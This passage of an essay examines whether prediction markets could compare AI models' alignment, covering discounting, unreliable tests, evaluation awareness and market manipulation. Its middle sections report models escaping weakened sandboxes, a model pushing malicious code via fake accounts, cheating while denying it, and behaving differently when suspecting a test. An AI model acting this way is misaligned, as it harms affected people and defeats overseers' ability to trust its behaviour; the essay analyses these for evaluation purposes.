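Time reduces the incentive much further. At a return of 5% a year, a dollar invested in 2026 would grow to about $4,860 by 2200, so a contract certain to pay $1 in 2200 would be worth about a fiftieth of a cent today. Nobody would hold either side of the contract to the end for profit, however confident they were.

At the same 5% rate, even a contract certain to pay $1 in five years is worth only about 78 cents today. If traders had to wait that long for evidence about the aims of models A and B, a contract on those models would probably need a subsidy, or a platform that paid interest on the money it held.

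Traders can also sell before the closing date, and in Yudkowsky's market this is the only realistic way to profit. To do so, they have to predict what later traders will think, as in Keynes's beauty contest. The eventual payout normally limits this kind of speculation, but in this market it will come after almost everyone now trading can expect to be dead.

### Payouts that nobody can collect

Some contracts fail to reflect traders' beliefs even if they resolve soon. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2030, and trades at 10 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 30% has an expected profit of 20 cents from buying Yes, but if Yes wins, no one will be alive to spend the dollar. If she buys No for 90 cents, she gets $1 in every future where she could use the money. So pessimists and optimists should both buy No, which pushes the price of Yes towards zero whatever they believe.

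Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan got around this in 2017 by paying the pessimist first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 2030. With a 5% return after inflation, Caplan's $100 would have grown to about $189 by then, so the terms are fair to someone who puts the risk at nearly 6%. The arrangement works between two people who trust each other to pay. An exchange would have to collect debts years later from people who had expected to be dead by then and might therefore have spent the money.

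A contract on A and B could have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B's hidden aims lead to a disaster that nobody survives, which would certainly make A the more aligned model. In the other 90% of cases, each model has a 50% chance of being the more aligned one. The overall chance that A is more aligned is then 0.10 + 0.45, or 55%. But traders can collect only if there is no disaster, so they ignore the cases where the comparison matters most and price the contract at 50 cents.

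Yudkowsky's market partly avoids this. It pays on the reason for a good outcome, so there are survivors whenever it pays. But this also means that its prices don't show how likely a good outcome is. A trader who expects extinction and one who thinks the danger is imaginary could both price an answer at 30 cents.

### A market that works as a poll

One reply to these objections is that they assume people trade for money. Manifold's currency buys very little, so a trader who puts 500 units on "alignment turns out to be easy" gives up little by waiting until 2200, and may be saying what she thinks. Traders, like survey respondents, can be honest because they gain nothing by lying.

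The reply is plausible, and the 593 traders are some evidence for it, because hardly any of them can have joined for the payout. But if it is right, the price lacks most of what makes a market price useful. Nobody earns much by correcting a mistaken price, and the traders who care most or have the most play money have more influence on it. The market is then a poll of people who chose to take part, some of whom answer many times. Asking each of the 593 traders once would be a better way to learn what they believe about alignment.

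## Whether current alignment tests can settle a contract

If a contract on models A and B paid on the result of a published test, it would not need a poll or a judge's opinion. The quality of such a contract depends on the test's reliability and construct validity. A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and it has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. Counting the words in each model's answers is very reliable, so a contract on which model writes more would settle without argument, but word count has no validity as a measure of alignment.

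A contract settles fairly only if the test behind it is reliable. Any result from a named source can settle a contract, even a coin toss, but if a second run of the test could easily put B ahead of A, traders are betting partly on luck. The price reflects alignment only if the test is also valid, meaning that it measures alignment. In the formula for judged markets, chance errors bring *s*, the probability of a Yes when the claim is true, closer to *f*, the probability of a Yes when it is false. If a test measures something unrelated to alignment, *s* equals *f* no matter how consistent the results are.

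The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* could be reliable without being valid for settling a contract on alignment. Models choose between two people, companies or countries, for example by naming the one whose growing influence they would welcome more. Each pair appears in both orders to cancel any preference for the first option, and a formula like the one used for chess ratings turns thousands of choices into a ranking. The result ranks countries by a model's preferences rather than ranking models by alignment, so to settle a contract with it, someone would first have to decide which countries an aligned model should prefer.

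### A developer's own tests

System cards contain a lot of detail about alignment, and Anthropic's rely heavily on an automated behavioral audit. *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is better. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same summary, Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 on misaligned behavior, 1.05 on cooperation with misuse and 1.03 on compliance with deception.

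On that last measure, no later model can improve by more than 0.03, so a difference in the second or third decimal place would decide a contract on two good models. Anthropic also changed the audit for Mythos Preview by adding real computer tools, so scores from different cards are hard to compare unless the company retests the older model.

The cards do rank models in words. Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. A contract could rely on a statement like that, but most of these statements compare a company's models with each other, and the hospital may be choosing between two companies' models.

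The clearest figures come from tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks a model can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and reports that the test had more than 1,800 scenarios.

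Across 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material about 700 times and Mythos 5.2 about 56 times, a difference that chance cannot explain. Opus 5.5 did so about 59 times. If the true rates were 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, and Anthropic ran 1,800 new scenarios on each, their order would reverse more than a third of the time. The test is therefore reliable enough to settle a contract comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2, but not one comparing Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5.

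*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a second sandbox test from Anthropic. Siren gives a model a routine task and puts something that would help finish it outside the sandbox. Faisal counts 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains that Siren distinguishes between trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but their rates of unauthorised use were only 0.6 to 1.6%. The rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

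One company produced three figures in one month for how often Mythos 5.2 breaks out of a weakened sandbox: 3.1%, at least 21%, and at most 1.6%. A contract worded only as "escapes its sandbox less often" would leave the judge to pick among them. In both tests, though, Mythos 5 behaved much worse than its successors.

The rates also depend on the prompt. Faisal reports that naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules made every model 68 to 96% less likely to reach outside. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed it by six points at most. A hospital whose prompt gives the model broad authority could see far more of this behavior than one whose prompt sets clear limits. 杨 notes Anthropic's warning not to expect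 Siren's rates in real use.

The model tested may also differ from the one people use. Siren's results are for models without the safeguards that Anthropic puts in its products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as Mythos 5.2 with added safeguards. When Fable blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers if it is about cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it is about biology, according to Pogorelec. A contract on how Fable 5.2 behaves for its customers would therefore depend partly on two other models.

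Anthropic also gives an overall verdict on the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which would be easy to look up when settling a contract. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that this risk is still "low", but complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides such questions by "vibes". A contract on the verdict would be a bet on the company's judgement, much like the contracts on AI Safety Levels.

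### Outside tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several developers, so its results could settle a comparison that no system card covers. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given. This is close to the developer's sense of the word, and a contract could use the definition unchanged.

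The same test doesn't always distinguish between models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. A contract on whether a model cheats would have resolved Yes for all five, so ranking them would have required a contract on how often each one cheats.

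The strongest outside evidence about Mythos 5 came from a July 2026 test in which AISI measured the model's cybersecurity skills, rather than its alignment, with internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. Nine in 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

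Before the incident, Anthropic's system card said Mythos 5 behaved in a more aligned way than other developers' models. A contract settled on that statement would have paid traders who bet on Mythos 5, and they would have kept the money afterward, like the Kalshi traders who won on the first Oscars figure. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both later found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. The card could still be right about average behavior, because aggression in cybersecurity tasks is only one part of alignment.

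The problem was not entirely new, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced the incident and three others partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which the company had described in earlier system cards. A careful reader could have found the warning in the details, but a contract based on the summary would not have reflected it. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

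An outside tester can also stop testing. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after the incident and resumed most of its work around 1 October. By then it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the tests' design. A contract due in September might have had no result to settle on. A contract due in December would have a result, but it would come from a changed test and be hard to compare with July's.

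AISI plans to publish some results regularly. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, gives one figure that a contract could use, the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The figure measures how well safeguards resist people trying to misuse a model, so a model with bad aims of its own could still do very well on it.

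### Models that judge one another

Anyone can run a public benchmark, so it doesn't depend on one company's reports. The benchmark that best fits a contract on "more aligned" is *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025). It compares models against a "constitution", a written list of criteria for a value such as kindness, and uses the models themselves as judges.

Each comparison uses three models. Two answer the same question without seeing the criteria. The third, the judge, is shown the constitution and both answers, but not which models wrote them, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. It compares the answers in both orders, and if its choice changes, the comparison counts as a tie. In an example from Chang and colleagues' slides, the question is how humans will become extinct. Claude 4 Sonnet, as judge, found one answer cynical and mocking and preferred the other for its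 compassion.

Chang and colleagues then fit a statistical model to about 30,000 such comparisons. For each judge *i* and each model *j*, it gives a number *T*ᵢⱼ, roughly the chance that judge *i* would choose *j*'s answer as the best of all. These numbers form the trust matrix, and each judge's row adds up to 1. A model's final score *t* is the average trust it receives, with each judge weighted by its own score:

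*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*T*ᵢⱼ

The definition looks circular because each score depends on all the others, but exactly one set of scores adding up to 1 satisfies it. Suppose models A, B and a third model, D, judge one another as follows.

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, B beats A by 0.43 to 0.37. With EigenBench's weights, A wins with 0.425, against 0.375 for B and 0.2 for D. D rates B far above A, but D's own score is low, so its ratings count for less. The result also depends on A's rating of itself. If A had given itself 0.5 and B 0.3, B would have won by 0.42 to 0.38.

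The weighting assumes that models which fit the constitution better are also better judges of it. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true of kindness but may not be true of plain speaking. They tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, with 15 models and no answer key. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models (89%) in the right order, nearly as good as the careful judge with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1. But science questions have right answers that good models tend to converge on, and it is unclear whether judges converge in the same way on what kindness requires. The 12 pairs in the wrong order were probably mostly close ones, which are the pairs people would most want to bet on.

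Chang and colleagues also collected judgements of kindness from seven volunteers. On average, a volunteer's ratings differed from a model's about as much as from another volunteer's. This is some reason to think that a panel of people would do no better than the models, though seven is a small sample.

EigenBench has two limits as a source for the hospital. First, when Chang and colleagues used system prompts to give five models five different personas, such as a Taoist or a corporate one, the persona explained 79% of the variation in scores and the model only 21%. Second, the benchmark measures average behavior and deliberately leaves rare disasters to other research. If B answers every question kindly while waiting for more access to the hospital's computers, its score will not fall.

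Spiral-Bench, the test with a user prone to delusions, is much narrower. A second market on it, Manifold's *Which LLM Maker will hold the top Safety Score for Spiral-Bench*, resolves to the company whose model leads the table on 1 January 2027. Almost nobody has traded on this one either. Three AI models grade 30 simulated conversations, and a formula converts the grades to a score from 0 to 100. In a tie, the company whose model appears first on the page wins. According to the question, the method may change before the deadline, so a company could gain or lose first place without any change in its models.

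The three graders are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Anthropic and OpenAI are also the favourites, at 34% and 31%. If graders favour models from their own family, Google's models are at a disadvantage, and a trader who knew the size of the bias could profit without knowing anything about how the models treat vulnerable users.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives AI companies letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, governance and openness. The grades are easy to read, and the index compares companies that share no other test.

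But it grades companies rather than models. Anthropic developed both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, so a buyer couldn't use the company's grade to decide which of the two to avoid. The grade could even rise just when a company's model looks worst, because a company that promptly publishes an embarrassing result deserves credit for openness.

### Whether the tests agree

If several imperfect tests ranked models in the same order, it would hardly matter which one a contract used. EigenBench allows a small check of whether rankings agree, because Chang and colleagues ran it on five models with the same constitution for kindness but three sets of questions.

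| Set of questions | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from Reddit | Gemini 2.5 Pro (1567) | Claude 4 Sonnet (1530) | GPT 4.1 (1478) | Grok 4 (1468) | DeepSeek v3 (1419) |
| Moral dilemmas for AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro (1543) | Claude 4 Sonnet (1538) | Grok 4 (1493) | DeepSeek v3 (1468) | GPT 4.1 (1433) |
| Requests to a chatbot | Gemini 2.5 Pro (1568) | Grok 4 (1559) | Claude 4 Sonnet (1460) | DeepSeek v3 (1448) | GPT 4.1 (1403) |

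Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on every set of questions. Of the ten pairs that the five models form, the Reddit questions put eight in the same order as the dilemmas do and seven in the same order as the chatbot requests do, more than the five expected by chance. But Claude 4 Sonnet leads Grok 4 by 62 points on the Reddit questions and trails it by 99 on the chatbot requests. A contract on which of the two is kinder would have paid either side depending on which questions were used, a choice that has nothing to do with the definition of kindness.

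Models with similar scores can swap ranks even when the questions stay the same. For the same five models and the same constitution, Grok 4 is 9 points ahead of GPT 4.1 in one of the paper's experiments and 10 points behind in another. When Chang and colleagues varied the wording of a different constitution, on conservatism, models' scores had a standard deviation of up to 16 points. A 10-point lead is therefore too small to bet on, unlike the 99-point lead.

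The same paper has some evidence on whether AI judges favour models from their own family. Scores showed no apparent bias towards the model that had written the constitution. Adding Claude 3.5 Haiku to the group raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score by 13 points, but adding Sonnet lowered Haiku's by 7, whereas mutual favouritism should have raised both. This evidence covers only one model family and one constitution. Models' ratings of themselves are much less reliable. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness but came sixth of eight, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest marks and came third.

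Another concern is that alignment tests may partly measure capability. If they measured only capability, a contract on alignment would duplicate the contracts on the best AI model. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was less aligned than its more capable recent models, which fits this concern. The sandbox results don't fit it, because Mythos 5 misused outside material in 25.8% of Siren's scenarios, while Haiku 5.5, from the company's smallest line of models, did so in no more than 1.6%.

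Capability could also distort a sandbox test in the other direction, because a model that cannot find the way out will look well behaved. Siren partly addresses this by counting attempts separately. The newest models reached outside the sandbox in at least a fifth of scenarios but rarely misused what they found, so lack of skill is probably not the main reason for their low misuse rates.

### When a model suspects a test

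All these tests share a weakness if models can recognise them. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found evaluation awareness in models from other companies too, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

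Suppose B misbehaves in half of the situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, it misbehaves in half of the remaining 4%, or 2% overall. A makes honest mistakes in 2% of all situations, so the two models get the same score. In the hospital, where B might suspect a test only 10% of the time, it would misbehave in 45% of cases, compared with A's 2%. The test is perfectly repeatable but has almost no validity for comparing these two models.

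The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is like B, because a model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise, which is what Anthropic asks of its models. There is little evidence on how the suspicion affects behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure based on Mythos 5.2's internal workings. In 43% of audit transcripts, investigators found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the change in behavior.

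In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. A model that thinks nobody real can get hurt may behave worse in a test than outside it, so it is not obvious whether tests make a model look more or less aligned than it is.

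*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports one small experiment on the size of the effect. peralice took a task on which both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 tended to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%, and Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 both with and without the line, but adding it doubled the gap from 23 percentage points to 46. A third model that cheated 20% of the time in both conditions would rank below Fable 5.2 with the line and above it without. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task.

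The same uncertainty applies to newer models' good results. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether later Claude models behaved better in replays of the incident because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. A contract on which model attacked less would resolve the same way under either explanation. The difference would matter a great deal to the hospital, because only improved training would make the model behave better on its wards.

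Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, and discount the affected results. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

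### When the gap is large

A defender of test-based contracts can reply that this matters little when the gap between two models is wide and the behavior is serious. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, so it is hard to believe that Mythos 5.2 is really the worse of the two.

A rough check supports the reply. Telling Fable 5.2 about the test cut its cheating to about a fifth of its previous rate. If awareness had the same effect on Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, and no effect on Mythos 5, the corrected rate for Mythos 5.2 would be about 15%, well under half of Mythos 5's. Awareness would have to hide more than nine-tenths of Mythos 5.2's misuse to reverse the order. The correction uses a figure from a different task, so it is only a guide to how much distortion it would take to reverse the order. Far less would be enough to reverse a small gap like the one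 between Opus 5.5 at 3.3% and Sonnet 5.5 at 5.1%.

Bad results are also harder to explain away than good ones, because a model with bad aims has a reason to behave well when it suspects a test, while a well-meaning model has much less reason to behave badly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat undesired behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model believed it was in a simulation. On this view, if a contract asks whether a model will fail a serious test, a Yes resolution is more informative than a No.

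A wide gap between two models on one test can disappear on another. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But on a coding task without deliberately planted bait, Fable 5.2 cheated as well, and peralice's overall impression was that the two models lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading to a similar extent. The threefold gap seems to have been specific to tasks recognizable as traps. A company can also train a model on the behavior that a test measures, which improves the score more than the model's conduct elsewhere. 杨 reports that Anthropic thinks training on respecting boundaries may have contributed to the newer models' Siren results, but that it has not fully established the cause.

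The sandbox figures support only the claim that Mythos 5.2 is much less likely than Mythos 5 to use material it has no right to. That matters to a hospital that keeps patients' records on the same network as the model, but the hospital can learn little from the figures about whether either model would flatter a patient or mislead a doctor.

A market would be most useful to the hospital before Anthropic publishes the figures, when the hospital has to decide whether to buy the current model or wait. After that, it can read the figures itself. A price of 90 cents on "the next Mythos model will misuse outside material less than a quarter as often as this one" would be a good reason to wait. Employees who had already run the test would be best placed to set that price.

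## Manipulation of judges, sources and models

Anyone who wants a contract on models A and B to pay out can try to manipulate the price, the judge who applies the criteria, the source the judge reads, or the models themselves. Trading can move the price for a while but doesn't change the payout, whereas manipulating the other three can change who gets paid. The employees who learn a test's result first are often able to change it.

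### When manipulation pays

Suppose a trader spends $30,000 on 100,000 Yes contracts on "A is more aligned than B", at 30 cents each. If she can force the market to resolve Yes, she collects $100,000, a gain of $70,000.

Her attempt may fail, though. If it has a 60% chance of working and the contract otherwise resolves No, she gains 0.6 × $70,000 = $42,000 on average and loses 0.4 × $30,000 = $12,000, which leaves $30,000. A $5,000 bribe would then be worth paying, unless she also faced, say, a 20% chance of a $150,000 fine. In general, manipulation pays if

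*mG* + *B* > *C* + *F*

where *m* is the chance of success, *G* the gain on the position, *B* the expected benefit from outside the market, *C* the cost (including the expected loss on the contracts if the attempt fails) and *F* the expected penalty.

*G* is small in a small market because her own purchases push the price up. If she paid 45 cents on average, she would gain only $55,000 by forcing a Yes. Alan Cole, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, observes that the markets most open to manipulation are usually small compared with the wealth of the people who could manipulate them.

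That is less reassuring for alignment, because *B* can be much larger than *G*. If being called the most aligned model is worth $5 million in sales to A's developer, a 60% chance of it is worth $3 million, and the $42,000 from the contracts hardly matters. The developer doesn't need to own any contracts, so a limit on each trader's holdings would not stop it. Some of the benefit could come before resolution, since a company can advertise a high price.

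### Pushing the price

The simplest way for a developer to raise its model's price is to buy Yes contracts. Suppose the fair price of Yes is 55 cents and A's developer buys until it reaches 80. A No contract now costs 20 cents and is worth 45, so an informed trader gains an average of 25 cents on each one she buys while the developer holds the price there. On 10,000 contracts she gains about $2,500, enough to pay for some testing of the models, so the developer is in effect funding work that could show its price is wrong.

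Hanson thinks manipulators can make prices more accurate. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* compares them to noise traders, whose trades are unrelated to an asset's value. Markets with more noise traders generally have more accurate prices, because the chance to profit from them attracts informed traders.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price close to some target. Other traders don't know the target, but they have a rough idea of what to expect and allow for it, so the average target has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the returns to informed trading.

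Much of the early evidence suggested that markets resist manipulation. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) recounts that traders in laboratory markets anticipated manipulators' orders and discounted them, and that historical attempts to move election markets had only brief effects. But in at least one laboratory experiment, well-funded manipulators with a single aim stopped the market from producing informative prices.

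The largest field experiment also found that the effects of manipulation can last. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to have their price pushed up five points, pushed down five points or left alone. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down was about 10 points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days. After two months, other traders had undone less than half of the change, even though it reflected no information.

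Prices recovered faster when traders could compare them with a Metaculus forecast on the same question. In those markets, 47% of the push disappeared within a week, compared with 23% in the others, though a difference of that size could be chance. Busier markets also recovered faster. Rasooly and Rozzi got broadly similar results in a second experiment with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. They suspect that a five-point push was small enough to look plausible, and that a much larger one might not have lasted.

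These results don't refute Hanson, whose theory is about average accuracy when traders know that someone may be manipulating the price. Manifold's traders had little reason to suspect manipulation. But the average market in the experiment had 27 traders, far more than the Manifold questions on Spiral-Bench, and nobody publishes an independent probability that A is more aligned than B. So a developer could probably keep the price of such a contract a few cents too high for weeks.

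Hanson's argument also needs a resolution that the manipulator cannot influence. The informed trader bought No at 20 cents because she thought it had a 45% chance of paying. If the developer can force a Yes, she loses her 20 cents to the developer. Traders who suspect this have good reason not to correct the wrong price.

Hanson treats sabotage for profit as a separate problem. For instance, someone could sell a drug company's stock and then poison its product. He knew of no documented case of anyone profiting this way, and thought small new markets would add little to the danger.

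Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts provide strong evidence of non-violent manipulation. They pay according to whether Bitcoin's price rises or falls over five minutes, so no judge has to interpret the outcome. But a trader who has bet on a rise can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to lift the price that settles the contract. Dai and colleagues found that after the contracts launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about half in the ten seconds before settlement. Part of the price movement then reversed within ten seconds, which would be odd if the traders had been reacting to news.

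Dai and colleagues looked more closely at the 10% of these contracts with the most unusual late trading. When that trading went against a side priced at 90% or higher, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% normally. They identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million on these contracts in two months, while ordinary customers lost $7.6 million.

Dai and colleagues picked out the accounts by their profits, so some of the owners may just have been lucky. A rule change provides better evidence of manipulation. In August, Polymarket began settling on an average price, soon fixed as the average over the final minute, so a ten-second push moved the result only a sixth as much. The surge in late trading largely disappeared. Dai and colleagues applied the same method to the 79 days before the change and found 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million. Those accounts made $8,000 in the 79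 days after it. Lucky traders would also have earned less in the second period, but luck doesn't explain why late trading fell.

### Swaying the judge

People traded $7 million on a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. The contract resolved Yes in March, although Ukraine had not officially agreed to a deal. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025) reports that the price went from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March. Users accused a "whale", a large holder of UMA tokens, of swinging the result.

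Astral Codex Ten puts more weight on timing. The two countries seemed to reach an agreement in February, but UMA's voters decided that it didn't count. In March, a group of Yes holders tried again when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. They argued that the February agreement did count, and the vote moved towards Yes.

With two minutes left, a Polymarket employee announced that the company favoured No. Voters almost always follow such a statement, but it was too late for them to switch. Polymarket then changed its opinion to Yes, apparently to avoid being on the losing side. The final vote was 99% for Yes, which on its own would make the case look clear.

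The two accounts are compatible, because a large holder's votes count for more when few others vote. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) also warns that concentrated token holdings can influence resolutions. The 65% threshold that UMA later adopted makes it harder to force an answer, but anyone with more than 35% of the stake can block one.

At 9 cents, 100,000 Yes contracts would have cost $9,000 and gained $91,000 if they paid. Any attempt with more than a 9% chance of success would have made money on average, before other costs. UMA's small fine for voting on the losing side deters voters less than the risk to the value of their tokens. A voter with $2 million of tokens loses $100,000 if the scandal cuts their price by 5%, but a large enough bet would earn her more than that.

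A similar vote on A and B would be harder to expose. Anyone could check that Ukraine had not signed, but a voter paid to call A more aligned could defend the vote by citing whichever test A did best on. An unclear claim makes honest mistakes more likely and also lowers the expected penalty, *F*.

AI judges could be manipulated too. In the EigenBench example, A's win depended on its rating of itself. A's developer could train A to prefer answers in A's own style, which would work even though the judges don't know who wrote each answer.

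### Altering the source

An honest judge will still give the wrong answer if someone tampers with the source. In November 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month. According to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout*, the outcome depended on a single intersection. The contract's source was an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington.

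Shortly before a Polymarket contract on the war in Ukraine resolved, somebody edited a map of the war to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket paid out on Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that people had bet $1.3 million and that some made as much as 33,000%. That return implies a price of about 0.3 cents per contract, so 100,000 contracts would have cost about $300.

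The exact sequence is unclear. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the false advance on the map by the morning of 15 November, while the Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) dates the edit to the following night. The statement calls the edit unauthorised but doesn't mention betting. The institute soon removed one researcher's name from its website, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that he had been fired. Neither the institute nor these reports show that he placed a bet.

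The institute had never agreed to settle bets. It told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects to the use of our maps for such purposes". Its readers were mostly officials, soldiers and journalists, and a one-night mistake would have done them little harm. It now marks the map as provisional while staff are editing it, which should help a judge who checks for the label.

The publishers of AI benchmarks are in a similar position. A research group may keep its results in a table that several people can edit, because until now a wrong number that stayed up for an hour has harmed nobody. If a contract is settled from the table at noon on 31 December, a wrong number during that hour could determine who gets paid.

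Physical instruments are vulnerable too. Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the temperature in Paris with one sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. Euronews (2026) reports that on 6 April the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes, while other sources showed different figures. According to ABC 17 News, one user won $14,000 on that day's reading, and a user won $20,000 on a second spike later that month. Météo-France, the French weather service, complained to the police. The cause was rumoured to be a hairdryer but had not been confirmed.

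People can also pressure whoever writes the source. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a war correspondent at *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had landed in an open area near Jerusalem. His short post became evidence in a dispute over a Polymarket contract. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes messages that threatened his life and his family, including one that gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie". A researcher who published a score that decided between A and B might get similar messages and have less experience handling them.

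### Changing the outcome

Sometimes a contract resolves correctly because someone has made the claim true. Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words would come up during a call between the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and its investors on 30 October 2025. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, ended the call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3".

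Armstrong told his listeners that he had been following the market, and later described the remark as trolling. He is worth about $10 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten, so he didn't need the money. In terms of the condition above, *G* may have been zero and *B* consisted of a joke, but *C* and *F* were also close to zero. The price was a forecast of what Armstrong would choose to say, and he could see it before choosing.

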